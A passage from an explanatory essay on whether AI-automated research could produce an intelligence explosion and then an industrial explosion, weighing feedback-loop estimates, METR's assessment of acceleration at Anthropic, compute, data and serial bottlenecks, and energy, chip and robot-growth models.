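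The futurist Ramez Naam expects very rapid AI progress but no intelligence explosion anytime soon. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he calculates from current data that the feedback would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" just to sustain itself. This looks incompatible with the estimates of r, most of which are above 1.

The two sides differ largely because they assume AI does different shares of the research. The estimates of r assume that AI does all of it. Naam starts from the present loop, in which people still do a large part. He credits his comparison of loop strengths to the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Tadepalli describes that model as a framework for measuring how strongly one quantity responds to another in practice, whereas Tadepalli's own model derives these responses from assumptions about tasks.

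The two sets of numbers could both be right. As in the simplified model of linked sectors, the strength of the loop is roughly r multiplied by AI's weight in the research. If r is 1.5 and the weight is 10%, the strength is 0.15, and the loop would have to be nearly seven times stronger to sustain itself. Full automation would raise the strength to 1.5, which is more than enough, even if r stayed the same. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains from automation haven't yet reached the threshold, but they think newer systems are approaching it.

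The dispute is partly about how quickly AI will take over the remaining research. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's reasons for doubt. AI can so far automate only short pieces of the research process. Each gain in AI's ability should speed up research by less than the last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power. Naam also saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating.

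The argument about resources is weaker than it looks, because steady growth in the idea production function requires exponentially increasing research effort whenever β is above zero, even when r is 1.5. That requirement limits progress only if the improved software can't supply the effort. The same reply applies to the finding by economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that AI progress has sped up but each unit of it costs more than the last. Rising costs imply that β is above zero, which almost everyone accepts, but they don't imply that β is larger than λ.

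Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* gives a different reason for scepticism. It expects AI systems to become central to their own development, but with more waste and repetition as companies add more of them, so that progress looks closer to linear than exponential. This corresponds to a low λ in the equation. At λ = 0.6, a thousand times as many AI researchers would raise the pace of progress about 63-fold, and at λ = 0.3 only about eightfold. A low λ also reduces r. Estimates of r that compare past progress with research effort already include duplication among human researchers, but thousands of copies of the same AI system might duplicate each other's work more than people do.

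The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes for the opposing view, compares AI research with mathematics. In 2023, language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by late 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI became so good at mathematics because computers could check its answers and let it practise thousands of times, and that much of AI research can be checked in the same way. The comparison is better evidence that AI can become more capable quickly than that it can keep improving itself on fixed hardware. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but testing a new way to train a large AI system may take a great many chips.

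Naam's last argument, that there was no sign of acceleration, is the one that new evidence has done most to weaken.

### What the companies report

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a few per cent of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

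Such figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the company progresses. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took people as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if people spend much of the time they save checking the results.

Asking staff about the effect is also unreliable. Anthropic surveyed its employees for a risk report in February 2026, but METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. Earlier METR research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

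In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that the speed-up from AI was significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an unpublished version that was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

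METR's staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own index, which combines the results of many tests, were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies gave 1.4.

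Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration. METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it, though other factors probably influenced the initial acceleration in late 2025. They also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

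This is the best public evidence that the loop already has a substantial effect, but outsiders can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

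Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when its progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) If the acceleration kept compounding, a simple extrapolation would put superintelligence less than a year away.

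The assessment can't establish whether the benefit will compound. A company that goes from one unit of progress a year to two, and then stays at two, gets a large but constant benefit. A self-sustaining loop would take the company to three and then four without additional staff or chips. METR would need a longer series of measurements to distinguish between the two.

OpenAI and Google say more about how widely their staff use AI than about how much faster it makes them. OpenAI reports AI assistance in "practically all parts of the company", and Google reports it in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas. Willison (2026) highlights a chart from OpenAI's account of its own research, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, under the heading that coding agents are reshaping daily work. But sceptics also get some of their best evidence from OpenAI's data. Its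 GPT-6 model failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days, and Theo Jaffee, whom Smith cites, uses the company's figures to argue that AI hasn't fully automated even the smaller research tasks.

None of these companies has tested the loop with a fixed supply of chips. Anthropic's training compute kept growing while its models' scores rose, and compute growth can contribute to progress even when it isn't accelerating. The reports therefore show that AI can speed up progress at a company with plenty of chips, but they don't directly measure what would happen if the supply stopped growing.

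## Does finding better AI designs itself require more compute?

Engineers can rarely predict from theory whether a new design will improve an AI system, so they have to test it. They train one model with the change and one without it, then often repeat the comparison at a larger size, because a change that helps a small model may not help a big one. Experiment compute is the computing power used in these tests, as distinct from the compute that trains the final product or runs AI systems that do research. Every test uses chips and electricity, so finding a better design depends partly on physical resources.

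Finding better AI designs takes a lot of compute. According to an Epoch AI estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI used about 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs and the other 90% for training that didn't directly shape a public product. AI systems that do research now need the same chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers would multiply without a similar increase in the chips available to test their ideas.

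### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between researchers and experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure it from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If compute can easily replace researchers, a company should buy much more of it per employee when it gets cheaper:

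ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/p) + constant

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between research compute and employees (σ) at 2.58. This means that when pay rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.6% more research compute per employee. On this estimate, researchers and compute can easily replace each other.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments each company could run at the scale of its own leading models, which they calculated by dividing its research compute by the compute it used for training. This gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

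The same history can suggest either that compute can replace researchers or that it can't. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if it could replace researchers. But training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so a full-scale experiment became more expensive relative to pay. Companies still spent a growing share on experiments, as they would if hiring more researchers couldn't make up for running fewer experiments.

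Whitfill and Wu give the conditions below for an explosion, assuming AI can do everything a human researcher does and the number of chips stays fixed. The weight of compute in research is γ (gamma).

| σ | Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | r > 1 | The usual condition for the software loop |
| 1 | (1 − γ)·r > 1 | r above 3, if γ is two thirds |
| Below 1 | β < 0 | Ideas that get easier to find as technology advances |

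If β were below zero, a constant number of human researchers would already produce accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. The middle case is also demanding, because *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute a weight of about two thirds, which cuts the effective returns by two thirds, to below 1.

Even with σ below 1, progress could speed up a great deal before the shortage of compute stopped it. The next table uses the standard two-input formula, with equal weights for labour and compute, and doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find.

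| σ | Pace of progress with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | No upper limit |
| 2.58 | 330 | No upper limit |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that estimates for labour and capital elsewhere in the economy imply that AI progress could reach at most between 2 and 100 times today's pace. Forethought expects σ in AI research to be between 0.83 and 1, so compute would hold back only the later stages of an intelligence explosion. This range rests mostly on the judgement that unlimited superhuman researchers could surely speed up progress more than tenfold. Forethought puts the chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware, at 10–40%.

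Whitfill and Wu's data can't settle the question. They took a press report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This fixes the number of full-scale experiments by assumption, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for training that year, though it defines experiments more broadly. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ also fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices another way. The difference between 0.89 and 1 could be chance, but the result leaves open which row of the table of conditions applies.

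### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Small experiments would be enough to find better AI designs if an idea that halved the compute needed to train a small model also halved the compute needed to train a large one. Forecasters have usually assumed something like this. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, and found little sign that the improvements had changed how performance rises with scale.

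*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested where the gains came from by training a small modern language model with its improvements removed one at a time. Most of these had less than doubled the model's efficiency. All the tested improvements together made it only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the standard design before 2017, which reads text one word at a time.

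They then trained models of several sizes. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, processes all the words in a passage together. Its advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and 1/29 to reach a better one. They extrapolated these results to the much larger training runs of 2023 to get the figures below.

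| Improvement | Gain in efficiency by 2023 | Share of all doublings | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352-fold | 72% | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold | 16% | Yes |
| Everything else counted | 2.6-fold | 12% | No |
| Together | 3,360-fold | 100% | |

An earlier version put the total at 6,930, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* bases its lowest measure of efficiency growth on that figure. With a tiny training budget of 10¹⁶ operations, the same improvements might bring only a 20-fold gain.

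The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, so the 352-fold gain is a long extrapolation. It is sensitive to how well an LSTM would perform at larger sizes, where nobody has trained one as carefully. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference in scaling by 25%, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. They didn't run experiments on training data, and their study ends in 2023.

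If future improvements follow the same pattern, researchers who can run only small experiments will gain less from each discovery and may not recognise the best ones. For example, a design might need four times as much compute as its rival at 10¹⁶ operations, but double in relative efficiency with every tenfold increase in scale. It would break even at 10¹⁸ operations and be 16 times as efficient at 10²², but anyone who tested it only at 10¹⁶ would reject it. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), by James Tillman and Tom Davidson, discusses what this means for automated researchers with small experiment budgets.

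Davidson, who is generally sceptical of bottlenecks, takes this one seriously. In Forethought's analysis of data limits, he writes that if algorithms would have improved only half as fast without growth in training compute, estimates of r should be halved. That would lower the estimate for language models from 1.89 to about 0.95, just too low for an explosion.

A good reply to this, though hard to test, is that companies may have found methods that suit large models because they were building large models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers with a fixed number of chips would look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Leading companies had little reason to try this, so their past progress is a poor guide to how well such a search would go.

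### Getting more from each experiment

Researchers can also avoid large experiments by training models of several small sizes and extrapolating the trend, which can reveal what a test at one size would miss. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage this way, using models far smaller than any commercial one. But extrapolation can mislead. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI mistakenly recommended putting most additional compute into larger models and relatively little into more training data. Later work traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models the OpenAI researchers had tested. Correcting it accounts for the 3.7-fold gain in the table.

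Forethought also argues that experiments need less compute as software improves. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. This doesn't help with experiments near the size of the leading models, because efficiency gains make those models more capable too, and the ratio of research compute to training compute stays the same. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the past ten years, as training runs grew much faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet progress didn't slow down. This is fair evidence against a strict need for full-scale tests, but weaker evidence about progress with a fixed stock of chips, because total research compute was still growing, and a leading company could have kept running as many large experiments by buying a bigger share of the world's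 chips.

Better judgement about which experiments to run could also save compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how much, using eight open-ended research tasks such as choosing training text and making a model resist hostile prompts. The AI system under test decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI coder, the same for every participant, writes and runs the programs. Programming skill therefore has little effect on the result. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. At least two of 24 recruited experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt set the standard.

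The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score and the AI system needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, achieved 0.03. The multiplier of leading systems doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. If the recent trend also held in the companies' own research, better judgement would be increasing what they get from each hour of computing faster than the world is adding AI chips.

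AI systems are getting much faster at matching an expert, but the quality of their final results has improved far more slowly. Relative to the experts' best results, it has doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 AI submissions for originality and found none with a component that was new to the literature. None of the human submissions had one either, so the tasks may not require one.

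The tasks leave out much of what makes frontier research expensive:

- Every task comes with a quick and reliable score. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, and Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to rule out chance.
- Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, so the tasks don't test whether an AI system can tell which problems are worth solving.
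- All the work fits on one chip. The results can't show whether good judgement about small models carries over to large ones, which is the difficulty that scale-dependent ideas create.
- Experiments run one at a time. A multiplier of 2 means finishing in half the time on the same chip, not finishing on time with half the hardware.

Careful thinking also uses compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it became 1.38 times as efficient with experiment compute, a gain that could be due to chance, while the total cost rose by 53%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a METR experiment in which AI agents worked to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the easy improvements cheaply, but spending beyond the first few thousand dollars per run brought almost no further improvement. Returns to spending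 on human researchers declined much more slowly.

### Steps that have to wait for one another

Some delays would remain even with plenty of chips. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and start again from what they have learned.

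More chips let AI researchers run more experiments side by side, but shortening each experiment takes a technical advance, such as faster chips, because some training calculations need the results of earlier ones. If an idea needs ten successive rounds of testing and each round takes a week, a million researchers will still need ten weeks unless they find a way to skip rounds. They can't test every possible model at once, because a model with ten trillion parameters, each limited to two values, would have 2 to the power of ten trillion possible versions.

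The idea production function sets no such limit, however low λ is. In Trammell's model, useful research effort can't exceed what current tools allow people or machines to divide up, carry out together and recombine. Better tools raise this ceiling, and what happens after automation depends on how quickly it rises. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual forecasts hold. If it rises more slowly, but still faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

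AIs doing research would start with an advantage over human researchers, since new copies need no training and can share code and results exactly. But the copies also share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Hardly anyone has studied how many AI agents can work on a problem before adding more stops helping. Researchers could test this by giving larger and larger teams of agents the same problem and a fixed amount of time.

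The main training run is often the longest wait, though Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much such waits would slow an intelligence explosion.

### Data from outside the data centre

An AI system can generate its own training data when it has a good simulation. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the news publication Transformer, mentions AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours. A computer can simulate chess perfectly because the rules are complete, but nobody has a complete set of rules for the human body or a busy factory.

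In Forethought's analysis, Davidson accepts that a lack of data could delay the automation of AI research, partly because few records show good research judgement. He doubts that it would stop an intelligence explosion once research is automated, because software progress means getting the same ability from less compute and less data. The loop of AI improving AI therefore doesn't depend on a growing supply of text, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments.

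He sees two more serious problems. Companies now improve their data by recording what human experts do, and that source runs out when AI surpasses the experts. AI systems also rely on millions of human-written articles, discussions and programs to understand the Transformer. If AI invents a successor, no such material will exist, and the next generation of AI may understand its own design less well than the Transformer.

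Davidson argues that these handicaps make every step harder by roughly the same factor, so if each step would have been quicker than the last, it still will be. In the earlier example with r = 1.5, infinitely many doublings fit into 5.8 years. If every doubling took 50% longer, they would fit into 8.7 years. The argument fails if the handicap grows. If each new design were harder to learn from scratch than the last, this would have the same effect as a higher β, and r could fall below 1.

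For work outside AI research, Davidson expects an explosion to produce a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. He thinks a method discovered in a data centre would probably work elsewhere, as the one behind AlphaZero worked for both chess and Go. He also thinks companies could then gather the remaining data within months. That timeline is plausible for office work, where a task takes hours and companies can record thousands at once, but less plausible where results take much longer to observe. A better learner might need far fewer patients to judge a treatment, but measuring their five-year survival would still take five years.

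## How fast can energy, chips and factories expand?

A company that runs short of compute can build another data centre if it can get the chips, electricity and money. The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was less than 2% of the world's electricity. It equals an average of 55 gigawatts (GW), roughly the full output of 55 large nuclear reactors. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3% of the world's electricity.

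Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025, while total electricity use rose by 3% (the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*). Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50%, according to the trade publication Enlit World. At that rate, it would double every 20 months. But the IEA expects these data centres' electricity use only to triple by 2030, which is about 25% a year, and it sees near-term bottlenecks.

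In the IEA's latest outlook, fewer than 100 planned data centre projects would together need as much power as the United Kingdom at its peak, the Chinese financial site 金融界 reports in *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026). British demand peaks at around 50 GW, so the average project would need more than half a gigawatt.

AI's electricity use rose even though each task needed far less of it, a rebound effect of well over 100%, at least for now. Enlit World reports that the electricity needed per AI task is falling tenfold or more a year. If people had kept giving AI the same kinds of task, 50% more electricity would have powered at least 15 times as many. The number of tasks probably grew by less than that, because people also moved to uses that take more energy.

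### The forecast of 1,500 nuclear plants

The biomathematician Rafael Lahoz-Beltra made one of the most specific arguments that energy would prevent a Singularity. In *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor*, Lahoz-Beltra (2014) treated the internet as the physical basis of a future superintelligence. At the time, the internet used the output of about 30 nuclear plants, which Lahoz-Beltra took to be 2% of the world's electricity. Lahoz-Beltra projected that if the internet kept growing with the technology of the time, it would need 990 plants by 2045. By 2062 it would need 1,500, equal to all the world's electricity, and would collapse. Lahoz-Beltra (2018) repeated the figures in a journal version.

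Lahoz-Beltra's two dates both fit a rise of exactly 30 power plants a year from 2013, which would have reached 390 by 2025. Data centres used the output of about 55 plants that year.

That straight line is odd, because the essay's argument rests on exponential growth. In the text, stored information doubles every two years. If energy use had done the same, it would have reached 1,500 plants by about 2025. The program in the appendix uses a growth constant of 2, which makes information grow more than sevenfold every year, and it contains no equation for energy.

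The main mistake was to assume that energy use would keep pace with information. Energy use less than doubled between 2013 and 2025. If information doubled every two years, it grew 64-fold over the same period, so by 2025 each stored byte needed about one 35th as much energy. Lahoz-Beltra said that better technology could remove the limit and proposed computers that would store knowledge in DNA, but engineers removed much of the limit by improving ordinary computers.

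The figure of 1,500 plants may still prove right for data centres. If their electricity use keeps growing by 17% a year, they will need the output of that many plants in about 2046. That would probably be only about a quarter of the world's electricity by then.

### What a gigawatt buys

According to *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, by the physicist Damon Binder, a server with eight AI chips draws about 12 kilowatts and costs about $275,000. The building, cooling, power equipment and network bring the total to $425,000 per server. One gigawatt can therefore run about 83,000 servers, or 670,000 chips. The servers cost $23 billion and the whole site $35 billion.

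The next table spreads these costs over five years and assumes that electricity costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. It leaves out staff and interest.

| Cost of one server | Per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Server, including its chips | $55,000 | 60% |
| Building and equipment | $30,000 | 32% |
| Electricity | $7,400 | 8% |

If the price of electricity doubled, computing would cost only 8% more. The entrepreneur Casey Handmer likewise said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that solar power adds little to the overall cost and that "what matters is having the chips".

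But chips can't run without power, and waiting for it costs far more than the power itself. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, according to *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025). If the chips for a one-gigawatt site sit idle for a year, they therefore lose about 30% of their value, or nearly $7 billion, which would pay for eleven years of the site's electricity. A sensible company would buy the chips later, but it would then lose the work they could have done. Either way, it can afford to pay several times the normal price to get power a year sooner.

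A company can have a data centre running in two to three years, but power lines and power stations usually take longer (the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*). *Unlocking AGI* (2025), an episode of the technology podcast Moonshots, gives the wait for a new gas turbine as 4.5 years, though a podcast isn't an ideal source for that number. If that figure is right, a dollar will buy almost five times as much computing when the turbine arrives as it did when the company ordered it.

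Energy is abundant compared with what AI uses. Moonshots also reports that China added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51 GW. Much of the Chinese capacity produces power only part of the time, but even if it averages a fifth of its maximum, it would supply more electricity in a year than all the world's data centres used in 2025. In 2025, solar power contributed more than any other source to the growth of the world's energy supply, for the first time (the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026)). Data centres accounted for less than a tenth of the growth in electricity demand.

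Companies lack a large, steady supply of electricity at a particular place within a year or two. This limits how fast they can expand, but it would become a general energy shortage only if growth continued for a long time. If the electricity use of all data centres grew by 50% a year, it would take ten years to reach about what the IEA expects the whole world to use in 2030.

### Memory, chip factories and money

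Companies have to wait for memory chips as well as power. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026) cites an estimate by the market researcher IDC that AI orders and supply agreements take about half of the world's memory-chip capacity. AI companies are getting more memory by outbidding phone makers, which leaves less for everyone else. Once they have the other half, further growth will depend on new factories.

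People disagree about how hard it is to build more chip factories. One commenter on Binder's first post expected chips to limit AI before money or energy did. Another suggested that the hard part would be extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits, and that manufacturers could quickly expand production of less advanced chips. Binder doubts that chips would be the bottleneck. Chips make up a small part of the capital that a fast-growing economy needs, so investors could spend far more on them and start earlier. But Binder admits that data on a larger industry might obscure a bottleneck in chips. This is a good objection, because spending more doesn't guarantee that a specialised supplier can deliver sooner.

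Five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects this to rise by 75% in 2026, to about $700 billion. At $425,000 per server, that would pay for about 20 GW of data centres. The IEA's projection implies that data centres' average power use will grow by only about 11 GW a year until 2030. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since companies also invest in other things and don't run every server at full power, but they suggest that these companies could pay for more computing than they can get chips and power for.

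Money would become the limit later. If investment kept growing by 75% a year, it would reach $6.6 trillion in 2030, about a twentieth of current world output. Investors would be unlikely to provide that much unless AI were already earning a great deal.

### Where AI's recent progress came from

AI has progressed because companies bought more chips and because both chips and software improved. We can estimate how much each contributed by multiplying the yearly gains together and calculating each one's share of the total doublings. Suppose that spending grows by 75% a year, as the IEA expects for 2026, and that computing per dollar grows by 41% a year, doubling every two years. Davidson and Hadshar say that software efficiency doubles in a year or less, and Chan and colleagues use an estimate of 2.5-fold a year.

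| Yearly gain from software | More spending | Better chips | Better software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 35% | 22% | 43% |
| 2.5-fold | 31% | 19% | 50% |
| 9%, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 56% | 35% | 9% |

In the first two rows, knowledge (better chips and software) accounts for about two thirds of the progress. Software's share there is close to the 46% that Tadepalli estimated from the growth in AI's time horizons.

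The last row, based on Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, shows roughly what software's share would have been if researchers had never been able to train larger models. Some software helps only when there are more chips to run it on, so no accounting can divide the credit between the two. The percentages are also rough because the table omits training data and treats one year's planned investment as typical.

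### An economy that builds its own workers

So far, people have designed and built all of this equipment. If AI systems and robots could do this work, they could build power plants and factories, which would make more robots. Davidson and Hadshar call this feedback loop an industrial explosion and divide it into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, because workers would become twice as productive, organisations would run three times as well, and twice as many people would do manual work. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. In the third, molecule-sized machines build things faster than large machines can.

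They expect the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion and to go more slowly. A company can copy a trained AI system millions of times almost at once but would need years to build a million robots.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how quickly the number of robots could double with today's physical technology. American manufacturers produced $2.6 of value in 2022 for every $5.4 of physical capital, so factories could replace themselves in about two years, or less if they ran day and night. The second estimate is for a single robot, which would pay for itself in five months if it cost $100,000 and did work worth $240,000 a year. But more robots also require more factories to make them, and building those quickly is expensive. Both methods give a first doubling time of roughly a year.

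Binder gets a similar answer from much more detailed data. American statisticians record what every industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and machinery that go into aluminium. Binder uses these records to calculate how fast the whole economy could grow if it reinvested everything. Suppose an economy has $100 of equipment and makes $150 of goods a year. It uses up $60 of materials and energy to make them, and spends $10 replacing worn-out equipment. The remaining $80 can go into additional equipment, so the economy would grow by 80% a year.

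*The AI industrial explosion part 3* estimates from 2017 data that the economy would double in about 11 months, or about a year after allowing for construction delays. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) puts the doubling time at 20 months for an economy that reinvested only half its output. Today's economy grows much more slowly, mainly because extra factories would have no one to run them.

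### Does it need new knowledge?

Binder's economy doubles every year without any new inventions once AI can do people's work. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, an early model of the same change, also found very fast growth, but for a different reason. Hanson's growth rate is

(a + α·h + γ·c) / (1 − β − γ)

Here a is the yearly improvement in general technology (1%), h is human population growth (1.5%), and c is the rate at which computers get cheaper (35%, so that prices halve every two years). The output elasticities are α for human labour, β for ordinary capital and γ for computers. Hanson sets β at 0.5.

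| | α | γ | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers only assist people | 0.25 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Computers can do every job | 0 | 0.27 | 45% | 18 months |
| Computers can do every job but stop getting cheaper | 0 | 0.27 | 4.3% | 16 years |

The last row isn't in Hanson's paper but follows from the same equation. Without cheaper computers, automation adds almost nothing to long-run growth. Capital and computers have a combined elasticity of 0.77, so doubling both raises output by only 70%. Hanson assumed these diminishing returns to keep the estimate conservative and growth steady. In Binder's model, by contrast, doubling everything that machines can make doubles output.

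The two models therefore disagree about whether the economy would still depend heavily on something machines can't make, most obviously natural resources. Binder notes that mining is only about 1% of output, and estimates that poorer ores would lower the 79% growth rate by about two percentage points. Oil is the exception, because building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. Binder has the better evidence for the first few doublings, but after many more, the economy could run into shortages that today's prices don't reflect.

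Hanson also noted that, on hardware trends, computers as powerful as the human brain would be cheap by about 2025. This may well have come true. Binder's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ operations a second, though plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. At the server prices above, hardware that does 10¹⁵ operations a second costs about $9,000. Yet Binder wrote in August 2026 that AI was still not close to doing all the work people do. If the central estimate is right, the limit was knowledge of how to use the hardware.

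### How quickly can a power supply copy itself?

A solar panel's energy payback time is how long it needs to produce as much energy as went into making it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than 10% a day, even if nothing else limits its growth.

Binder applies this limit to the whole economy in *The AI industrial explosion part 4*. The figures below assume that robots do all the work and that no equipment exists just to serve human workers, so the first is faster than the estimate of a year.

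| Energy supply | Fastest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Present mix of fuels | 7 months |
| Free energy | About 5.5 months |
| Electricity from present solar panels | 17 months |

With the present mix of fuels, free energy would speed up growth by only about 30%, because shortages of machine tools and steel would then hold the economy back. Energy matters much more in an economy that runs on solar power, because today's solar power takes about 1.6 years to make up for everything that goes into it, far longer than any other industry. If fuel reserves run out, or people stop burning fuel to protect the climate, energy will limit the growth of an automated economy.

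Better design could remove most of this limit. Manufacturers build today's solar panels to survive outdoors for 25 years, which takes a lot of material. Such durability matters little in an economy that doubles every few months, so Binder designs a thin panel that lasts one year. Including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would generate as much energy as it took to build in 10.4 days.

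The factories need energy too. Normally a factory spreads the energy that went into building it over decades of production, but in a fast-growing economy most factories are new and have not produced much yet. The growth rate g, in fractions per day, then satisfies

10.4·g + 154·g² = 1

The first term is the energy for the power system, and the second is the energy for the factories, which matters more the faster the economy grows. Solving the equation gives a growth rate of about 5.4% a day, so the energy supply could double in 13 days. Including the time needed to build factories raises the doubling time to 16 days.

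Binder cautions against taking the precise numbers too seriously. The design depends on perovskite solar cells, which nobody yet makes on a large scale, and Binder worked it out with help from an AI system. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out after a few doublings of the world's power supply, although seawater contains more iodine and other designs might avoid caesium. Robots and chips have longer and more complicated supply chains than solar panels, and may take longer to double. Still, the difference between 1.6 years and 10 days comes almost entirely from design, so the energy limit on an industrial explosion depends largely on knowledge.

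### Starting from 16,000 robots

These doubling times describe an economy that already consists mostly of automated factories. Ours doesn't, and building the first ones would take several years. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, Binder models an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes and also receives a share s of the old economy's output. If the sector grows at rate g and needs v dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, it matches the old economy after

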